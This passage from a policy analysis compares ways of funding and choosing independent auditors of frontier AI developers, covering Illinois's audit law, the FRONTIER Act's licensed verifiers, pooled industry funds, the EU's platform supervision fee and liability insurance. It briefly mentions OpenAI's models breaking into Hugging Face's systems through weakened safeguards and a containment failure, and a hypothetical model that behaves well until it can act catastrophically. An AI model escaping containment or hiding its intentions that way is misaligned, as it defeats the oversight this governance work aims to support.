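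OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. Three technology trade groups opposed it because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or settled safety standards. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to prepare and that the law will create demand for auditors. That seems right for simple checks, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. But the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and until somebody writes such standards for AI safety, it will be hard to show that a lenient auditor fell short of them.

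The delay also has the disadvantage of giving developers time to shop for a favorable auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which is sensible for a company that wants to find its weaknesses early. But a company could also try three auditors in 2027, publish none of their reports, and hire the auditor whose report it liked best.

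The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but that list does not include the auditor. Employees who worry about sharing too much with an outsider, as some at OpenAI may have since the dismissals in October, therefore have no clear protection for talking to the auditor.

### Annual audits and ongoing assessments in the FRONTIER Act

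Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), they took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill would give most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

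Section 4(c) of the bill requires an annual compliance audit and copies much of the Illinois wording, including the bans on auditors having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on the audit's results. The bill covers developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so it would reach well-funded start-ups that the Illinois law does not cover. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising almost nothing.

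The bill is unclear about who sees the full audit report. Section 4(c) gives officials a redacted copy, but section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Together, these clauses appear to give the government the full report.

Section 5 applies only to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would have the much harder task of judging whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally.

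Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two honest IVOs agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. One puts the chance of disaster at 1%, calculates an expected loss of $10 billion, and approves the safeguards. The other puts it at 10%, calculates an expected loss of $100 billion, and rejects them. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that probability, so an IVO that wanted to please its client could choose the lower figure without saying anything provably false.

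| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor judges | Compliance with the Act's safety rules and the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who chooses the monitor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
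| Results-based pay | Banned | Banned | No rule |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the government, simultaneously |
| Government access to the full report | No explicit right | Apparently yes | Yes |

### How the government would license an IVO

An applicant for a licence would have to submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could approve the application only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". IVOs would also have to disclose their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and check their leaders and staff for conflicts of interest.

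The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which is a strange condition for companies whose clients would all be AI developers. Read strictly, it would disqualify any IVO that depended on developers' fees. A looser reading would cover only shares, joint ventures and personal ties, and would leave out the most obvious conflict, the fees themselves, as the 2002 conflict-of-interest rules for Alaska's observer providers did. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to settle this by regulation.

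The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable report or rewrite it before officials saw it. But the bill wouldn't stop the IVO from showing the developer a draft first, and the developer could press for changes then.

The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was good enough. If the IVO concluded that new information made an earlier favourable report wrong, it would have to issue a correction within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model. A developer that failed to hire an IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, whereas the Illinois maximum for a missed audit is $1 million for a first violation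 and $3 million for each later one.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. The most important ground for revocation is that a model the IVO approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence in that case by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This is a good rule because it gives IVOs a financial reason to report weaknesses in writing.

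Section 7 would add a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which would count the licensed IVOs, look for barriers to new ones and assess all the IVOs' independence from the AI industry. The review could show that most developers were hiring the same lenient firm, but Congress or the Under Secretary would have to act on that finding.

### The missing rule on IVO pay

The FRONTIER Act does not specify how much an IVO should earn or when a developer may end its contract. The ban on results-based pay, in section 4(c), covers only the annual auditor. Unless the Under Secretary added a rule, a developer could in principle offer its IVO a bonus for a favourable assessment, although the regulations on conflicts of interest would probably forbid this. Repeating the ban in section 5 would be safer.

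Section 4(k) of the bill sets a fee, but it covers only the cost of registering developers. Congress would have to find separate money to license IVOs, read their reports and investigate doubtful reports. A similar gap in the fisheries agency's budget stopped New England's herring monitoring.

Illinois does better on this point by charging each large developer a pro rata share of the cost of administering the whole Act, including any deficit from earlier years. If the state spent $2 million a year on administration and eight developers paid equal shares, each would owe $250,000. This levy is small and covers the state's administrative costs, not the audits.

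### Testing the safeguards with the leniency model

In the earlier model, an auditor gains from leniency when the expected loss of future work from an honest report (p × V) exceeds the expected penalty for a false one (q × S).

Results-based pay increases the auditor's reward for leniency. With the earlier illustrative figures, a $1 million bonus for a favourable report would raise that reward from $3 million to $4 million. Banning the bonus would bring it back to $3 million, which is still three times the expected penalty. The developer doesn't need to mention money, because the auditor knows that the contract comes up for renewal.

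Licensing works on S. Suppose that an IVO has n clients, each worth V, and that losing its licence would cost it all of them. Being lenient to one client then pays when

p × V > q × n × V

which simplifies to q < p / n. If p is 0.3, an IVO with one client gains from leniency unless the chance of exposure and revocation is above 30%. With three clients, the threshold falls to 10%, and with five it falls to 6%. V cancels out, so paying IVOs more would not help unless something else changed too.

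IVOs may have few clients to share. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, counts roughly five frontier labs and argues that government assessment could be faster than building a private industry from scratch. Five IVOs with one client each would depend entirely on the developers they judged. A single IVO for all five would depend much less on any one developer, since none could hire another IVO. But the government could hardly revoke the only IVO's licence, just as the fisheries agency never revoked an Alaskan provider's certification.

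Licensing therefore depends heavily on q, and the bill would give officials some ways to raise it. They could read the full report and its supporting evidence, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to think one had occurred. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

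If officials repeated a fifth of assessments, and had a 50% chance of exposing a lenient assessment when they repeated it, q would be 10%. That would barely deter an IVO with three clients and would not deter one with a single client. Repeating half the assessments would raise q to 25%. These figures assume that the Under Secretary revokes the licence whenever leniency is exposed, which seems optimistic.

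The bill does not require a different IVO to do the repeat, or require the government to choose that IVO. A second IVO that hoped to win the same developer's business later might also hesitate to contradict the first. The Under Secretary would do better to pick the second team and pay it from public money, but the registration fee could not fund this.

Other clauses reduce S. An IVO must not knowingly misrepresent anything material, but the bill's fines apply only to developers. People harmed in a disaster could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection seems reasonable, because few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But the bill would protect even careless IVOs from liability. Losing its licence would be almost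 the only penalty an IVO faced, so if the government rarely revoked licences, very little would deter IVOs from being lenient.

The Under Secretary could fix the renewal problem by regulation, for example by giving IVOs fixed terms of several years or requiring official approval before a developer dismisses one. The bill allows any rules "reasonably necessary" to administer the licensing scheme. But after *Loper Bright*, a developer could challenge a rule based on such a general clause, so Congress would do better to put fixed terms in the bill.

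### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, the American nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan so far. It argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write a fixed test into law. Under the bill, licensed IVOs would compete to develop better methods, and all would be held to the same public standard. The government could remove those whose work failed in practice. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

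The argument about methods is strong because a test that Congress chose in 2026 might be useless by 2028, and an IVO that invented a better one could use it without waiting for new legislation. Having competing IVOs also means the government has a replacement when it revokes one's licence.

But developers would be the customers in this market, and they may not want the most demanding assessment. Fathom answers that IVOs would be accountable for real-world outcomes. Catastrophes are rare, though. If an approved model had a 1% chance of causing a visible disaster while the IVO was responsible for it, outcomes alone would give a q of 1%, far below the 10% needed for an IVO with three clients. Officials would learn more from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happen more often, provided they traced those failures back to what the IVO had written.

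Fathom also wants the government to be able to push developers to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would make a developer explain how it planned to respond to an IVO's recommendations, but would not fine the developer for rejecting them. If an IVO risked its contract to report a serious weakness and nothing happened, it would have less reason to take that risk again.

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in Washington that the company backed parts of the bill, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support makes the bill easier to pass, but a developer gives up fairly little by supporting audits from a firm it can choose. Supporting audits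 from a firm chosen by someone else would be stronger evidence that the developer would accept an unwelcome report.

### The bill's prospects and its effect on state laws

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee session that month to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

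Federal AI legislation was still largely stalled on 30 November, when Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats would take control of both chambers of Congress in January. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a new version.

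If the bill did pass, it would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among those it would block. The sponsors want one national standard, but the timing could leave a period with no required audits. If the bill became law in July 2027, Illinois could no longer require the audits due to start in January 2028, and developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first federal auditor. Regulations for IVOs could take until January 2028, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, so the first IVO might not start work until 2029.

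Other states have been more cautious than Illinois. Virginia has ordered a study of whether an IVO system would work, according to DLA Piper, and Connecticut has opted for a pilot. California's SB 813, which failed, originally offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their models, which would have given them a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours nearly the opposite approach, in which developers are liable for harm and insure against it. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December that California lawmakers now want to put independent safety auditors inside the companies.

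### What Anthropic and Amodei have proposed

Amodei's November essay proposed principles for a federal law, including outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, mandatory risk assessments, and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

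Stronger government powers would make the choice of evaluator more important. If a critical report could stop a training run and cost a developer $1 billion, the developer would have a much stronger reason to avoid an evaluator who might write one, and p in the leniency model would rise.

In June, Anthropic published a framework for legislation that addresses this problem. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers could still pay evaluators under such a system, as factories in Gujarat have done with their auditors since 2015, but an evaluator would not lose work by annoying a developer.

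In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly shown members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If Congress takes up the draft, the assignment system will matter more than the ban on results-based pay, because only assignment would stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

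## Proposals for levies, pooled funds and insurer payment in AI

Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act both let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Under other proposals, the industry would still pay, but a common fund, a public body or an insurer would choose the auditor. Nobody yet pays for evaluations of frontier developers in any of these ways on a large scale. But developers already share a small research fund, and the EU charges large online platforms for their own supervision.

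### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Philanthropists could add to it. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would select and pay the assessors.

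An assessor would need experience of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong security. The fund would also approve evaluation methods and revise them as the technology changed. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, as the auditors of listed British companies do. Assessors could report attempts to interfere with their work through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

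The proposal is inspired by TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had good reason to want honest inspectors, because an explosion would probably wreck the boiler owner's factory. An AI developer might suffer only a small part of the harm from a serious accident, so it has less reason to want an honest assessment.

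### What 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, or 0.05% of capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They say this is close to what S&P 500 companies pay on average for their financial audits.

Suppose five members spent $19 billion, $30 billion, $50 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion in a year. The fund would receive about $140 million, enough for 280 evaluators at $500,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for METR. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people now work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. The fund could afford to employ much of the existing field, and would probably have to spend its first years training people.

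Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent often counts as an operating cost. Read strictly, the rule would charge the cloud company for building a data centre but charge the developer little for training a model in it. Companies also use the same data centres for advertising, search and AI, so they could partly decide how much of the spending was "related to" general-purpose AI. A better rule would charge developers for all the computing power they use to build models, whether they own it or rent it.

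### The research fund that developers already share

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to start the new fund, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Those companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, about what the smallest of the five members above would owe for one year.

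In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 organisations that had received more than $5 million in total. The fund had chosen them from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received money to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, received a grant for automated red-teaming of biological risks.

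These grants help evaluators develop tests, but they do not pay anyone to assess a particular developer. A grantee can finish its project without writing anything that might delay a product. The fund's record therefore provides little evidence of whether companies would keep contributing after a damaging assessment.

At the AI Safety Fund's launch, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said that the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, would administer the money with an advisory committee of independent experts. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. Meridian's closure was enough to put an industry body in control. A fund that selects evaluators should name a successor to its administrator in advance, and its rules should bar the contributors' own association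 from the role.

### Members that leave and members that pay the most

Membership would be voluntary, so a developer could still leave. In the five-company example, the largest member pays $50 million, or 36% of the budget, whereas Washington Mutual supplied no more than 15% of its regulator's revenue. If a harsh assessment made the largest member five percentage points more likely to leave, the administrator would lose an expected $2.5 million a year. It might therefore send that company a more accommodating team next time.

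Sanctions would also be hard to apply in a voluntary fund. Expelling a developer for obstructing its assessors would free it from being assessed and from having to pay. The fund could publicize the obstruction, but this would work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are also the most likely to join anyway. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors.

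Members could pay three years' contributions in advance. A developer that left would then lose the money it had prepaid, and the fund would have time to find other funding. Prepayment would help if a member left suddenly, but it would not bring in a company that never joined, so a fund meant to cover every frontier developer needs a law requiring them to contribute.

Making contributions compulsory would not settle who runs the fund. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a related proposal, covers this question in more detail. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, reportedly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed something similar for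 AI.

Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats and have developers jointly elect the industry's representatives, so that no company would own a seat. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent ones. This rule should produce members the companies respect, but it would also let the industry block anyone it fears. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

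Thomas would charge companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. Because every user of large-scale computing would contribute, each developer would provide a smaller share of the budget. The charge would also cover foreign and freely downloadable models that run on American servers. But Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI, so they could still pay very large amounts.

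### Cooperation among competitors

Competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and a common fund would give a few of them regular reasons to meet. Paying a neutral body to hire assessors seems fairly harmless. An agreement among members to delay their models until an assessment was complete would be more serious, as would fund rules that kept a new competitor from being assessed. Members could also deprive a strict assessor of work by jointly keeping it off the approved list.

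Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with these concerns. It could at least keep the companies from seeing each other's spending, release dates and results. Thomas would go further and have Congress create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. He suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act, which exempts some agreements among companies from antitrust law. An exception for safety tests should explicitly not cover prices or agreements to exclude an assessor.

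The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* objects to industry money for a different reason, arguing that no AI company's money should influence the definition of "safe" or "tested", and that developers should instead pay for shared testing tools. The AI Assessment Fund would break this rule because it would pay for assessments and also approve the methods, with industry's advice. The objection is a good one because if the approved test is too easy, every assessor will report the same reassuring result, and rotating assessors only helps when one of them is too lenient. A separate, publicly funded body could set the methods at modest cost, and the fund could pay for the much larger job of applying them.

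### Other payers in Appendix G

*Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues lists alternatives to payment by the audited company in Appendix G. A regulator could administer a pooled fund, as researchers did in the Gujarat trial. An industry body or an independent organisation could collect a levy from the whole industry, and even a small levy could greatly expand the number of auditors. Insurers could pay, or a scheme could combine several of these sources.

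The appendix also suggests that businesses using AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans wants to know how often the model makes mistakes, and would gain nothing from a flattering audit. But it has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. Each customer could also wait for another to commission an audit and then read the results.

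Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve the closest attention among these payers, though they do not recommend any of them. Another part of the technology industry already provides some useful evidence on levies.

### Europe's supervisory fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates illegal content and other harms on online platforms and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and their owners pay for that supervision. The Commission first estimates its costs for the coming year and then divides them up. The method is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), and is approximately

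basic fee = total cost × (users of the service / users of all the services)

with an adjustment for services that the Commission supervised for only part of the year. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous financial year. If that cap reduces one company's fee, the others make up the difference in proportion to their users.

Suppose supervision costs €40 million. Service A has 200 million users, while B and C have 100 million each, so their basic fees are €20 million, €10 million and €10 million. C's owner made a loss, so it pays nothing. B's owner made a profit of €20 billion, which caps its fee at €10 million, so C's share goes to A. If its owner's profits are large enough, A pays €30 million, or three-quarters of the cost, though it has only half the users.

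The DSA fee depends mostly on user numbers, and a profitable company can pay well below the cap. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). News reports sometimes present the cap as the fee itself. Insurance Journal (2025), for instance, described a fee of 0.05% of net income.

The fee has worked well as a source of money. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026, and that every company paid on time. The money arrives before the start of the year it covers, and the Commission can spend it only on this work. In Alaska, by contrast, the fisheries agency has to wait for the Treasury to release its fees, and has less to spend when fish prices fall.

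The Commission's main difficulty in 2025 was spending its money. It collected €58.2 million for the year but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The surplus will reduce what it needs to collect for 2027. A new AI regulator would probably have the same trouble while competing for more expensive staff. The Commission paid for the equivalent of 138 full-time staff at an average of about €153,000 each, including overheads. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of a good AI engineer. At that rate, 138 engineers would cost $138 million a year, nearly everything the five-company fund would raise.

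Collecting fees from platforms has not stopped the Commission from acting against them. In 2025, it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal investigations and imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X. A platform that dislikes a decision can't take its fee to another supervisor, as Countrywide did by changing its bank charter, and still serve most of its European users.

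### Lawsuits over the formula

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own user counts. The Commission had relied on estimates from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, because the companies counted users in different ways and some kept their figures confidential.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every company, but ruled that it should have set that method in a delegated act rather than in each company's fee decision. A delegated act is a type of EU rule that the Commission drafts after consulting national experts and that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The court therefore annulled TikTok's fee decision but not its duty to pay. It kept the decision in force for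 up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision.

The Commission appealed in the Meta case in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and it also appealed in the TikTok case. By March 2026, 11 cases over the fee were in progress, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the German retailer Zalando. In the newer cases, companies dispute both the user figures and the use of a whole corporate group's profits to set the cap, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

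Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports a more basic complaint, that profitable companies pay for loss-making rivals with large audiences. This would matter a great deal for AI, where a company can lose money for years while it builds some of the most capable models. Both formulas use 0.05%, but the AI Assessment Fund applies it to capital spending and the European formula applies it to profit. A developer with $50 billion of capital spending and a $5 billion loss would therefore owe $25 million to the fund but nothing under the European formula. For frontier AI, spending on computing power is the better base because it is closer to the activity that creates the risk.

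The EU may soon have an example of its own. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026), and the extra duties apply from the end of December. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has 159 million users in the EU. The first substantial fee for ChatGPT will probably be due in 2027. If OpenAI's accounts show a loss for the previous year, other companies will pay to supervise ChatGPT. The fee funds supervision of ChatGPT's risks as an online service, such as harm to children or elections, but would not fund any examination of how OpenAI trains its models.

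### Audits that platforms still buy themselves

Alongside the levy, each very large platform must still choose and pay an outside firm to audit it every year. The second round of audits, in 2024 and 2025, covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article from the audit trade.

These auditors have the usual reason to keep their clients happy, but the levy pays for officials who can question their work. In 2025 the Commission spent about €1 million on help from the EU's centre for studying algorithms, and more on outside experts in subjects such as financial scams and child protection. An auditor who expects a knowledgeable official to read the report has more reason to be careful. In the earlier model of leniency, this raises q, the chance of exposure, while p, the extra chance of losing the client, stays high. The same arrangement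 would suit the FRONTIER Act, under which officials depend on Congress for the money to check the verifiers that developers choose.

New York has already adopted a levy on AI developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large frontier developers pay for a new office in the state's financial regulator. A developer that does not pay its share is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, which gives it a much stronger incentive to pay than a voluntary fund would. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

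The office will collect incident reports and summaries of developers' own risk assessments, but New York's Act does not require it to hire evaluators. The Act divides the cost "pro rata" without saying whether that means by revenue, computing power or something else. Given the 11 lawsuits in Europe, it would be sensible to settle this before sending the first bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge.

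### Why insurers might want an honest report

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the evaluator should answer to someone who loses money when the evaluation is wrong. He would require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays people whom their AI harms. The insurer could employ evaluators or hire an independent firm. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than planned, and one that overestimated it could lose the client to a cheaper insurer.

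Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that certifies electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they insist on a safe one. A cyberattack by an AI model, however, could hurt a company that never bought anything from the model's developer, so customers put less pressure on the developer to be careful.

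The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. The government would not have to judge whether a model was safe, which Weil sees as an advantage over licensing verifiers. Insurers could require developers to fix weak safeguards as a condition of cover, and would keep monitoring them because the insurers' own money would remain at risk. Unlike certification under California's failed SB 813, the insurance would give developers no protection from lawsuits.

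Developers would still choose their insurer, and some could look for one that asked few questions. Weil argues that such an insurer would eventually lose money through its carelessness, but this may take a long time. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a large claim, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. The managers who sold the cheap policy could collect bonuses throughout that period. Weil accepts that making insurers bear risk is not enough by itself, and says they also need adequate capital and developers must bear part of each loss. Insurance regulators would have to enforce both requirements strictly.

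### Catastrophes that the premium leaves out

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme disasters. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so for losses above that amount it has no more at stake than an auditor the developer pays.

Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million. If an evaluator discovers that the chance is actually 0.2%, both figures double, and the insurer bears only 1% of the expected harm that the 0.1% estimate missed. The insurer would probably pay for a thorough study of ordinary data breaches and financial losses before it paid for one of catastrophic risk.

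Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure also matters because an insurer that has paid for a good evaluation would rather not share it with competitors. Without disclosure, the public might learn from it only that the developer had obtained insurance.

He also argues that many precautions reduce small and large risks together. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems through weakened safeguards and a containment failure, and much worse incidents could begin in the same way. Insurers that had to pay for the smaller incidents would demand better containment. This argument seems right for model theft and escapes from tests. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something catastrophic, since that model might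 never cause a smaller incident that insurers had to pay for.

### Missing loss data and government backstops

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has caused few large ones. Weil argues that insurers have often begun covering new risks without such records. They covered satellites before there was a history of satellite losses, and under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 they formed pools to insure nuclear reactors with no history of meltdowns. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018.

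For frontier AI, he suggests basing premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of evaluations and how widely the developer deploys its models. Insurers would charge extra when they could not tell how risky a developer was, which would give developers a financial reason to let evaluators in. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

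These examples show that insurers can set a price without data on past losses, but not that the price will be accurate. Some insurers may also prefer not to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked to exclude these risks from their policies, and urge governments to decide on those requests quickly. If a law requires developers to have insurance and no insurer offers enough cover at a price they can afford, the requirement becomes a ban. Weil would accept premiums high enough to make a developer slow down or change course.

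He offers two further models for losses too large for private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of every licensed reactor must contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. A similar rule for AI would make more money available for each claim and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. They might then support stricter evaluation of one another. But a trillion-dollar AI disaster would probably destroy much of the value of every AI company, leaving them less able to pay victims.

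The other model is the government's backstop for terrorism insurance, which shares the cost of extreme attacks up to a total of $100 billion a year. Congress could choose a different limit for AI. A backstop would help pay victims, but it would not make evaluations more honest, because the insurer has no financial reason to worry about losses taxpayers cover.

Weil would also let courts punish near misses. If an incident did $10 million of damage but had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the developer could owe about $1 billion in punitive damages. Developers would therefore pay for the risk of a rare disaster before one happened. But the court would need a credible estimate of that probability, from an evaluator whom neither side had chosen for the answer they expected.

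## Levies, pooled funds and direct contracting compared

Insurers might pay for evaluations of ordinary AI accidents, but their premiums are unlikely to reflect catastrophic risks, so most of the money for studying those risks would have to come through direct contracts, a levy or a pooled fund. The table compares these three models on five tests, and each entry is based on a case.

| Test | Direct contracting | Levy | Pooled fund |
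|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm choose or drop its monitor? | Yes. Captains off Alaska could refuse particular observers | Not unless it can change regulators. Nuclear plants can't, but Countrywide did | Not while it stays in the fund. Factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they drew |
| Does the money keep pace with the work? | Yes, if the law fixes the amount of work. Large Alaskan vessels pay for an observer on every trip | It depends on the formula. Alaska's levy shrinks when fish prices fall, while the EU sets its fee from each year's expected costs | Unknown. Researchers raised the money in Gujarat |
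| Can the monitor reach the needed expertise quickly? | Yes. Anthropic named Accenture within days of promising to embed evaluators | Often slowly. The European Commission underspent in 2025, partly because it hired late | Only if the experts exist. Gujarat had 42 audit firms, but AI has a handful of specialist evaluators |
| Who protects the individual monitor? | An employer that needs the client, plus any public agency that takes complaints, as in Alaska | The public body, though superiors overruled examiners at Washington Mutual | The administrator. Gujarat's auditors received a fixed fee whatever they found |
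| Who gets the report? | Whoever the law or contract names. In Alaska it is the agency, but in Illinois the developer sees it first | The public body, which may keep it secret, as bank supervisors do | Whoever the rules name. In Gujarat it was the factory and the state regulator |

Legislators could change some of these entries without changing the funding model. For example, Illinois could require auditors to send their full reports to the state while developers continue to pay the auditors. The power to drop a monitor is harder to separate from direct contracting, because a firm that hires its own monitor can normally decline to renew the contract.

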